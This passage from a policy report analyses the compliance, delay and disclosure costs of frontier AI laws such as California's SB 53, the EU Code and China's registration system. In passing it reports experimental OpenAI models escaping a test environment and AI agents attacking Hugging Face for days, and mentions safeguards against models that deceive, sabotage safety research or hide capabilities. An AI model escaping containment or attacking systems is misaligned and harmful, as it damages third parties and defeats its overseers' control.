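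A developer with a low score may still have low compliance costs, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their practices, and they can truthfully describe modest ones. A company whose framework scored 18% might need little more than some editing and a few new paragraphs to comply.

The same company would have more to do in Europe, because signatories to the EU Code must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and every framework was weak on this point. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, notes that the required framework mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had but is more specific, requiring, for example, that risk thresholds be defined beforehand. Prović works at the EU's AI Office, which has no obvious reason to overstate what the Code adds.

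### What companies added in 2026

Most of the big developers changed their voluntary frameworks a good deal when SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the earlier versions fell short of the new standard. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. The table gives Zhu's counts for five American companies whose revised frameworks came out after January 1, 2026.

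| Revision | Commitments added | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 26 | 4 | 56 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 57 | 13 | 11 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

Meta's new framework added 57 commitments to the 49 that Zhu traced in its earlier version, while Microsoft added eight. If the law prompted these changes, it required far more change from Meta than from Microsoft, and a single figure for "what large developers already do" would describe neither company. Zhu does not claim that the law was the cause, and companies also revise frameworks because their models have become more capable or they have changed their minds.

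Anthropic responded partly by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps alongside its main safety policy. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that this promise matches the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The statute requires only an annual review, so Anthropic has done more upkeep than the legal minimum, even though its voluntary framework was the highest-scoring to begin with.

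The number of commitments a company makes does not measure the hours of work they require. A company can add a commitment either by writing down something its staff have done for years or by promising a new testing program that takes a team of ten.

### Why companies disclosed unevenly

Critics can fairly ask why some companies didn't disclose voluntarily if disclosure costs so little. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the industry had not settled on norms of transparency and remained opaque in key areas. Zhu reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models, shows transparency declining after an early improvement. The index covers much more than catastrophic risk, so the decline doesn't show that safety reports in particular got worse. New York's Alex Bores told Transformer that companies had released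 models without public safety cards despite their 2023 commitments to the White House, and that this was the motive for the RAISE Act.

Uneven disclosure shows that some companies thought publishing wasn't worth it, but not that publishing was expensive. Even a small cost can deter a company when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a risk summary costs a developer $100,000 to prepare and brings it $20,000 worth of goodwill, while the public and other researchers gain $1 million worth of information. The developer will not publish, although $100,000 is a small sum for a frontier company.

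Competition makes this worse. A developer that discloses that its model gave useful answers about pathogens will attract press coverage, while a rival that ran no such test has nothing to disclose. When every large developer must publish, being candid is less of a disadvantage. Bores similarly described the law's purpose as setting a common minimum standard that still applies when a company faces quarterly profit targets or needs to raise money.

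Critics argue instead that companies were avoiding the commitments, rather than the work of writing them down. Stelling and Murray's team found that companies qualified the most important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A company that leaves itself this much room probably expects that keeping a firm promise would one day be costly. If so, the main cost of a mandatory framework comes from having to follow it.

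### What the companies have said about the laws

The companies' positions on these bills are some evidence of what they expect compliance to cost. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed it, and later supported Illinois's SB 315.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a public letter to Newsom that summer, it warned about compliance burdens on smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked California the next month to strengthen the law. OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training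 and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements.

A company may support a rule because the rule is cheap for it or because the rule is expensive for its competitors, so support from Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 is weak evidence that compliance is cheap. The 2025 letter is better evidence, because OpenAI conceded in it that large firms could absorb the cost even while arguing against state requirements. In 2026, OpenAI said that tightening security around its own tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but that was the cost of the safeguards themselves. A company could write a report about weak safeguards for much less.

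Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required. Meta was objecting to legal exposure, and it added 57 commitments to its own framework the following year, which suggests that writing commitments was not the main obstacle. Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### What the force of law adds to the same document

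Suppose a company's safety team posts this sentence on the company website: "We test every new model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release." As a voluntary statement, it might need one researcher and a quick review by the communications office. Once a state can fine the company for breaking its own framework, a lawyer has to ask whether "new model" includes a minor update, whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own engineers, and what happens if the test software fails the night before a launch. An executive then has to approve the wording, and the safety team has to keep dated records of every test so that the company can prove it ran them if it is investigated.

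In *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen advised clients that existing protocols and model cards might need more detail, that large developers would have to gather their scattered policies into one framework, and that lawyers would have to decide which passages a company could safely withhold. It also warned that misleading statements could now bring civil liability. SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they are following their framework.

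SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest and careful mistake should not lead to a fine. This gives companies another reason to keep test results and internal emails, which are the natural way to prove good faith. The exception does not protect a company that fails to follow its own framework.

Some of the legal work comes from unclear terms. Zhu points out that the statute requires a developer to publish a justification for a "material modification" but doesn't define the term. xAI published no account of any of the revisions Zhu studied, including the one in June 2026. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and whether it did depends partly on what counts as a material modification.

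Stelling and Murray's team also thought it was legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors wrote that one of the choices still facing California was how detailed frameworks should be. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer in 2025 that much in New York's original bill would depend on how the state attorney general interpreted "reasonable." The article called this a common issue for many laws.

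The cost of working out what a term means falls mostly in the first year or two, because companies can reuse the answer, but keeping records costs money every year. An estimate that counts only the hours spent drafting leaves out both costs.

### The first disputes under SB 53

The first public allegation came about five weeks after the law took effect and depended on the wording of a safety policy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework called for extra safeguards in case such a model acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these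 safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

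If OpenAI was right, a lawyer could have prevented the dispute by spending an hour on one sentence of the framework. Compliance could have taken much longer if the Midas Project was right, because the company would have had to build and check the safeguards before launch. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice," and then be honest about it.

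In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This alleged failure is a missing document, so it bears more directly on the cost of reporting. A company with OpenAI's resources could easily pay someone to write up an assessment it had already completed. If it had not completed one, the cost of complying would include doing the assessment.

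*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. This fits the statute, which counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Senator Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. The episode suggests that companies will seldom bear the cost of filing incident reports in California. By the state's own account, hundreds of AI agents attacked another company for two and a half days without triggering the duty to report.

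The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

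As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. More information should come from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, and the Attorney General must start doing the same for whistleblower reports.

### The fine and the larger risks

A simple formula gives the fine that a company should expect on average:

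expected penalty = probability of a finding × fine

Suppose a large developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will find it broke its framework once. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the expected penalty is $100,000. A legal review that cut the risk to 5% would save $50,000 in expected fines, and a company that cared only about fines would not pay more than that for it.

The expected penalty would be much higher if one failure counted as many violations, but it is unclear from the statute whether it does. If a court treated each day of a 90-day failure as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $90 million, and a 10% chance of incurring it would mean an expected penalty of $9 million. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, so the same 10% chance gives an expected penalty of up to €30 million, which would justify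 a great deal of legal review.

The Californian fine is probably the smallest concern for most large developers. The law firm Steptoe warned clients that they could also lose goodwill among AI users after a breach. Customers who buy AI for banks or hospitals may care more than most about a finding that a developer ignored its own safety policy. Nobody seems to have measured this loss for frontier developers, and it would be very hard to separate from the damage done by the incident that revealed the breach.

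Lawsuits under older laws can also demand much more than SB 53 does. California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the activities it considers dangerous, and for a company racing to train its next model, restrictions on testing could easily cost more than $1 million. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its deceptive practices law, and its Attorney General's Office is seeking to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. In August, 15 states demanded transparency over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer organizations also sued five leading AI companies in November to halt further development.

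None of these cases depended on a frontier reporting law. Other laws already let states sue over misleading safety claims, so much of a developer's legal exposure is not an incremental cost of SB 53. The law could still increase that exposure indirectly. Private parties cannot sue a developer under SB 53 for a bad framework, but they can quote the framework in a suit brought on other grounds. Requiring a company to publish more about its safeguards also gives plaintiffs more statements to compare with what happened. Such comparisons can be useful in court filings. California's complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were secure and closely monitored while failing to follow its own internal policies.

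Whistleblower suits under SB 53 add little to this exposure because a successful employee can obtain only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to the legal publication Regulatory Oversight (2025).

### Whether liability makes companies less candid

The threat of liability might make the documents worse. Lawyers will want to soften specific promises in a draft, because a vague promise, such as one to "consider appropriate measures," is hard to break. If every company followed this advice, reporting laws would produce longer but less informative documents, and researchers who used to explain their doubts in public would learn not to write them down.

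OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a company that has had to defend one loosely worded safeguard has a strong incentive to write the next one more narrowly. But companies were already writing vaguely before they faced any fines. Stelling and Murray's team published its low scores and examples of discretionary language in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect.

Zhu's counts allow a rough comparison. Excluding entirely new commitments, 78% of the material changes in revisions before 2026 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, versus 72% in revisions after SB 53 took effect. If liability had caused a general retreat, this share should have risen.

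Zhu also measured how often companies disclosed what they had changed. A change counts as silent if the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, doesn't identify that change and its direction. The silent share was 60% across three revisions before the law and 67% across five afterward. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be chance, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from it. Over the whole period, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

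The comparison has other weaknesses. Companies knew by September 2025 that SB 53 was coming and had seen drafts of the EU Code before that, so their lawyers may have started softening the text early. Language models did much of the coding, and no one besides Zhu independently coded the changes. The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's framework was among those they coded.

One of Zhu's examples shows what a loss of candor can look like. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x" relative to the rates of 2020 to 2024. A later version compares the acceleration only with "historical rates," and DeepMind's announcement said its capability levels had been "sharpened." Without the number, outsiders will struggle to check whether a model meets the threshold. A cautious lawyer would recommend this kind of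 edit, but Zhu's evidence does not show that legal advice prompted it.

Anthropic's two documents suggest that a company can also adapt by putting the commitments it is sure of keeping in a compliance framework and its more ambitious hopes in a separate policy. That might preserve some candor, because staff could still write freely in the policy. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever the company makes them. Using two documents also makes changes harder to follow. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into the compliance document, and Zhu found that the company's account of the revision never mentioned the connection.

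Any loss of candor may show up more in system cards, which Zhu's comparison excludes, than in frameworks. Frameworks contain promises about future conduct, while system cards contain test results, and a nervous company would be most tempted to leave out an embarrassing result.

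## Delay: whether reports hold up the release of models

A lawyer who spends one more day on a system card costs the developer a few thousand dollars. If the launch has to wait for that work, the developer also loses a day of sales from the new model, which can be worth thousands of times as much. For the richest developers, a reporting duty that delayed launches even slightly would cost far more in lost sales than in staff time.

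### What a week's delay costs

A short formula gives the size of the loss:

cost of delay = revenue per day × share added by the new model × days late

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from its share-offering documents published by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. That is about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, delaying its release by a week would cost Anthropic about $129 million in revenue. This is some 230 times $562,000, the highest yearly paperwork cost calculated earlier at $200 an hour.

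The calculation assumes that the extra revenue would start on launch day and that revenue lost during the week's delay is never recovered. In practice, customers take time to move to a new model, and some will just pay a week later. But if the model's successor still launches on its original date, the delayed model has a week less on sale, and that revenue is lost. The loss could last longer if a rival launches in the meantime. The 10% is a guess, but not an unreasonably high one for a company whose revenue grew by about 47% in a single quarter. New models were probably not the only reason for that growth, though.

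Forgone revenue also overstates the lost profit, because a developer that sells less spends less on running its models. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 15%, and after stock-based pay and other items it made an operating loss of $567 million. At a 15% margin, the lost week would cost about $19 million in profit. That is 34 times the annual paperwork bill, so a delay of about five hours would cost as much as a year of paperwork. The true loss could be higher, since research salaries don't fall when a launch slips.

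The ratio of delay costs to paperwork costs depends heavily on the company's size. Under the same assumptions, a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose about $960,000 from a one-week delay, which is less than twice the cost of the paperwork.

All of this matters only if the law delays launches. If reporting duties gave each launch a 5% chance of a one-week delay, Anthropic's expected loss would be about $6.5 million in revenue per launch.

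### What a developer must finish before launch

A task delays a launch only if everything else is ready first. Suppose a model finishes its main training on June 1 and needs six more weeks of tuning and customer trials. If the safety tests and report take six weeks in total and run alongside that work, the law does not delay the mid-July launch. If they take eight weeks, the company launches two weeks late.

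The American laws leave most of this timetable to the company. Under SB 53, no official has to receive, read or approve the transparency report, and there is no waiting period. In the text AGORA reproduces, the deadline applies only when a developer makes the model available to a third party, and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company can therefore continue its research, use a new model internally and send it to outside testers before the report is finished, though an unfinished report can delay sales.

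Illinois sets the same deadline for the transparency report, as Levi and colleagues note, and so does New York. Both states also require a disclosure statement from large developers in advance. New York requires developers to renew it early after a change of ownership or another material change, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. This could cause problems for a company that restructured just before a launch, but the statement isn't tied to any particular model. Illinois's yearly audits aren't tied to one either. They begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

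| | Before launch | By launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework in place (large developers) | Transparency report | Incident reports; reasons for framework changes |
| New York | Framework and current disclosure statement (large developers) | Transparency report | Incident reports; reasons for framework changes |
| Illinois | Current disclosure statement; framework from 2028 (large developers) | Transparency report | Incident reports; yearly audit from 2028 |
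| EU Code | Notice to the Commission; Framework; full risk assessment | Model Report or interim version | Incident reports; remainder of a late Model Report |

A report on an incident that happens after a model's release can't delay that release. A report on an incident during testing could, but the incident itself would be a more pressing reason for the company to wait.

The European timetable starts much earlier. Steptoe explains that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to meet the criteria for systemic risk. A company can form this expectation before training ends, because it plans its computing in advance and can estimate the total. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) then gives a signatory four weeks from that notice to finalize its Framework.

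Suppose a company decides in early January on a training run that will pass the threshold, and plans to release the model in September. It notifies the Commission by mid-January and finalizes the Framework by mid-February, seven months before launch. Early notice is a nuisance and reveals the company's plans to a regulator, but it moves paperwork away from the launch date. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it trains the model.

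The full risk assessment is more likely to cause delay. A signatory must complete it before putting the model on the market, and if it judges the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most risks and methods. This wouldn't delay a developer that already planned six weeks of testing, but one that planned two weeks might have to wait two more. A company of Anthropic's scale would forgo about $259 million in revenue over those two extra weeks.

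CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices," so some companies would probably have tested for less time without it. But that delay would come from testing, not reporting.

The Code reduces some of the paperwork. If a Model Report is late, the interim version needs to explain only why the company considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes risks more broadly. A company doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed.

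### How a launch could still slip

A company's own commitments can delay a release even when no official has to approve it. If a company promises in its framework to test a model for biological weapons capability before release, and a technical fault stops the test on the last day, it must launch late or break its promise. Before SB 53, it could have launched and explained later. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives companies a reason to take this choice seriously.

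Legal review can also hold up a finished report. It may take only an afternoon, but even that could delay the launch if the test results arrive the night before. A company can reduce this risk by drafting the report during testing and leaving blanks for the final numbers.

Updates could be harder to handle than major launches. A company that changes its models every few weeks must keep deciding which changes are substantial enough to need a new transparency report. California lets a large developer describe in its framework how it decides this, so a sensible definition of a substantial change would spare it most of the reports. In Europe, a company planning a change that materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks must complete a new assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the change. If a developer discovers such a problem in a model already on sale, the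 Code allows it a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

Each of these delays could last days but seems unlikely to last months. A delay of days is enough to cost the largest developers more than all the staff hours do.

### Registration in China

In China, officials act before a model's public launch, and the wait is measurable. Companies have had to file public-facing generative AI models with regulators since 2023, Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk of more than 6,000 filings.

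The pseudonymous Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed how the process worked in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company usually began with an ordinary algorithm registration, which was largely a formality. For a public-facing model, it then submitted a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, among other documents. It also opened test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials or their contractors tested the model, and the company retrained it, sometimes repeatedly, until the regulator was satisfied. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests prioritized controlling content.

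Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang says companies register their security assessments and don't need a license, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators treated registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan on whether regulators could delay a release, because they could keep a model offline.

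Qian says that a newly developed model usually waits two to five months, and that a company can apply only once the model is fully developed. The wait therefore falls just before launch, when it does the most damage. Beijing officials said at a February 2026 press conference that individual guidance for companies had cut the average wait there from four months to two (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Under the same 10% assumption, a company of Anthropic's size would forgo about $1.1 billion in revenue during even a two-month wait.

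Chinese companies nevertheless release models quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 generative AI services completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total since April 2024 to 748. Most of these are not frontier models, so the totals are weak evidence about the most advanced developers. But DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI also updated their Qwen and Kimi models rapidly that year.

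The registry covers families of models and rarely records new versions, which helps explain how companies can face long waits and still release models quickly. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry. A company may wait months to release its first model and then update it without another full filing, although Bit Wise found that regulators stay in touch with companies after launch. The wait would do much more harm if it applied to every version.

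Regulators publish only successful filings, so the registry is a poor guide to which companies registration hurt most. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of 305 known models had registered, but many of the rest came from research institutes that may never have planned a public launch. Bit Wise thought some companies might turn to business customers or launch abroad first while they waited. Either change would be a burden caused by registration, but it wouldn't appear in a count of Chinese releases.

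China may soon add an approval requirement for sending models abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies in October 2026. The controls would cover transferring a model or running it on foreign servers, but not access through a website, an app or an API. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already won state approval for global use of their models, according to a state-media-affiliated account cited in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). People outside China were using DeepSeek's models long before the reported approval.

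Chinese developers update their models often despite government testing and a months-long wait. A report that nobody has to approve is therefore unlikely to stop American developers from doing the same, though this comparison can't rule out a delay of a few days per launch.

### Early access for the US government

The US government has also held up American developers' releases, using powers unrelated to reporting laws. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

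Early access does not have to delay a release if officials test a nearly finished model while the company is also testing it. If a finished model sat unused for the full 30 days, a company of Anthropic's size would forgo about $555 million in revenue. Nearly all of the cost therefore depends on when the 30 days begin, and a company can plan for that if it knows the request is coming.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Just Security describes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export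 Controls Directive"*. The government had not published the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

The department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Customers around the world regained access to Fable 5 the next day, as Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The models had been unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic's revenue was about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so if the two models accounted for 10% of it, the interruption cost roughly $240 million. The real loss could be much smaller, because some customers would have used Anthropic's older models in the meantime, or much larger,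 because others would have left for a competitor.

DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare described the combined result as a de facto licensing system.

The events of June 2026 showed that government action can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in a month. That cost came from an official's power to stop people from using a model. California, New York and Illinois give their officials no such power over a release when a developer has filed its documents. The episode also makes the effect of California's SB 53 harder to see in the 2026 release record, because federal action, rather than the state law, could have caused any delay that summer.

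### Late launches in Europe

Europeans have often had to wait for AI products that Americans could already use. The best-known delays involved laws other than the AI Act, though people sometimes cite such delays as evidence against the Act.

| Product | Law at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Data protection | Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information; Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch |
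| Meta AI assistant | Data protection | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 after Ireland's regulator objected to training on users' posts; a limited version arrived in March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Data protection, as Axios reported; Meta itself blamed "unpredictable" regulation | Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence | Digital Markets Act | Apple said in June 2024 that rules on opening its systems to rivals put privacy and security at risk; European iPhones got the features in spring 2025, about five months after American ones |

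The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all four of these decisions. A company might have held back a product because it expected those duties, but Google, Meta and Apple did not give that as their reason. The laws that did affect them also impose requirements that a company can't meet by filing a report. Data protection law can forbid a company to use the data it wants for training, and the Digital Markets Act can require it to redesign a product.

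These cases show that large companies will delay releases in a rich market of about 450 million people for months when they consider a rule uncertain or expensive enough. The companies' explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company lobbying against a law gains from blaming it for a delay. Apple and Meta were both in disputes with European regulators at the time.

A launch after the AI Act's duties began on August 2, 2025 is a better test of the law. OpenAI, which had signed the Code, released GPT-5 on August 7, and European users got it at the same time as everyone else. The company could therefore launch in Europe without an obvious delay, but one launch is weak evidence, particularly since the Commission couldn't enforce the duties for another year.

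### Releases before and after SB 53

The record shows no noticeable drop in how often the leading developers released models after January 1, 2026. Long delays from SB 53 should have caused such a drop.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 about two and a half months later in August, and Opus 4.5 about three and a half months after that, in late November. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), an AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. SB 53 took effect during the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which was also about two and a half months. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were on sale by June 12, at most about four months after Opus 4.6.

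OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) confirms the December release. OpenAI then released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, and its Astra models by September. It therefore moved up two version numbers in the last four months before the law and four in the next seven, or about one every two months in both periods. This is only a rough measure, because companies can skip numbers or attach them to small improvements. Meta also released Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree.

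These dates are hard to reconcile with a rule that delayed each new version by three months. A one-week delay would be easy to miss, though, because the gaps between Anthropic's releases already varied by about a month for reasons other than SB 53.

A more basic weakness of counting releases is that it misses a constant delay. If a developer plans to launch on the first day of every third month and a law makes every launch exactly a week late, the company launches on the eighth instead. It still releases four models a year, three months apart, but its customers get each one a week late. Such a delay could cost Anthropic $129 million per launch.

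It is also unclear how often these companies would have released models in 2026 without SB 53. Bigger budgets and better coding tools might have sped up releases, in which case an unchanged pace could mean that the law caused a delay. Releases might also have slowed without the law because the easy improvements were running out, and SB 53 could then be wrongly blamed. Some of the released models may also fall below the threshold for a frontier model, which is hard to check because companies seldom publish how much computing they used for training.

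Researchers would normally deal with such problems by looking at similar companies that the law did not cover, but there are none, because all the leading American developers sell their models in California. Chinese developers are a poor substitute. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, and that Z.ai faces delays to its next model. It attributes the delays to limits on advanced chips and protections against distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A comparison with these companies would show American developers under SB 53 getting relatively faster, and researchers might wrongly credit the law.

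Developers' launch checklists would be better evidence of delay than any count of releases, because they record when staff finished each task. The law was holding up launches if the transparency report was regularly the last task finished, but not if the report was ready while engineers were still fixing bugs. No developer appears to have published such a record, including those that have complained about the burden of reporting.

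## Disclosure to rivals and to the public

Even a transparency report published on time can cost a developer money if rivals learn something useful from it. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on research that makes its models cheaper to run. If it keeps the method secret, it expects to earn an extra $15 million, so the research is worth doing. If it has to publish the method and rivals copy it, it expects to earn only an extra $8 million, so it drops the project and innovation suffers. The $7 million difference is the proprietary cost of disclosure.

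But publication also helps other companies innovate. If four rivals would each gain $3 million from the published method, the research would be worth $20 million in total, twice its cost, though the developer would still refuse to pay for it. Publication can also keep companies from repeating each other's work. If three companies would each spend $10 million to find the same method in secret, publishing the first one's result saves the other two a combined $20 million.

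Economic theory therefore can't settle whether compulsory disclosure slows innovation. The effect depends on how useful the information is to rivals and whether the company gets anything in return. Economists have measured the effect in two other fields and got nearly opposite answers.

### Company accounts in Europe

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) studied European rules that require limited-liability companies to publish their accounts and a management report on their risks, research and strategy. Each country can exempt private companies that fall below size limits it sets, and exempt companies publish little more than a short balance sheet.

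The economists took a standard European distribution of company sizes for each industry, applied each country's limits to it, and calculated what share of companies would have to report. More invention in one country could not change that share, whereas directly comparing companies that report with companies that don't would be misleading, because a company's inventions may make it grow past the limit. The economists then compared these shares with the results of innovation surveys from up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. Companies answer these surveys confidentially, so they had no need to hide their inventions from rivals.

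Requiring another 10% of an industry's companies to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share of companies that innovate, for example from 40% to 38%. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total innovation spending did not fall.

The last two results are compatible because a few large companies do much of the spending. Suppose nine small companies each spend €100,000 on innovation and a large one spends €5 million. If each small company halves its spending and the large one raises its own by 9%, the total stays the same.

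Breuer and colleagues found that companies that had to report innovated less, while others, such as their competitors and customers, innovated more. Smaller companies lost the most. Reporting was also associated with lower profit margins and lower sales of products new to the market, which fits the theory that large competitors can see from published accounts where small companies are making good money.

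Germany provided a second test because it didn't enforce its reporting rules until 2007. In local markets where more companies had limited liability, and so had to start reporting, innovation fell compared with other markets. In Germany even total spending fell, mainly in niche markets with only one or two companies.

In a 2021 draft of the study, Breuer and colleagues concluded that compulsory disclosure "discourages innovative activities." In the 2025 revision, they give equal prominence to the finding that total spending in an industry does not fall. They also warn that the shift toward large companies may come from the design of the rules, since the largest companies always had to report and only smaller ones faced a change.

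### Patent applications in the United States

The best evidence for the benefits of disclosure comes from a change in American patent law. Before November 2000, an inventor could keep a US patent application secret until the patent office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. The office had to publish later applications after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, warning that it would harm inventors.

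Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this warning with 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European "twin" for the same invention. Since 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed the treatment of only the American twin. Comparing the twins controls for differences in the quality of the inventions.

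After the change, later patents cited the American twins 14.7% more over ten years, and the citations came sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and inventors abandoned fewer applications, both signs that companies were wasting less effort on inventions someone else had already made. Companies whose patents became public about 16 months sooner than others' raised their research and development spending by 4%. This result is less certain than the citation results because it compares different companies instead of twins. Hegde and colleagues write only that publication "possibly" increases research spending.

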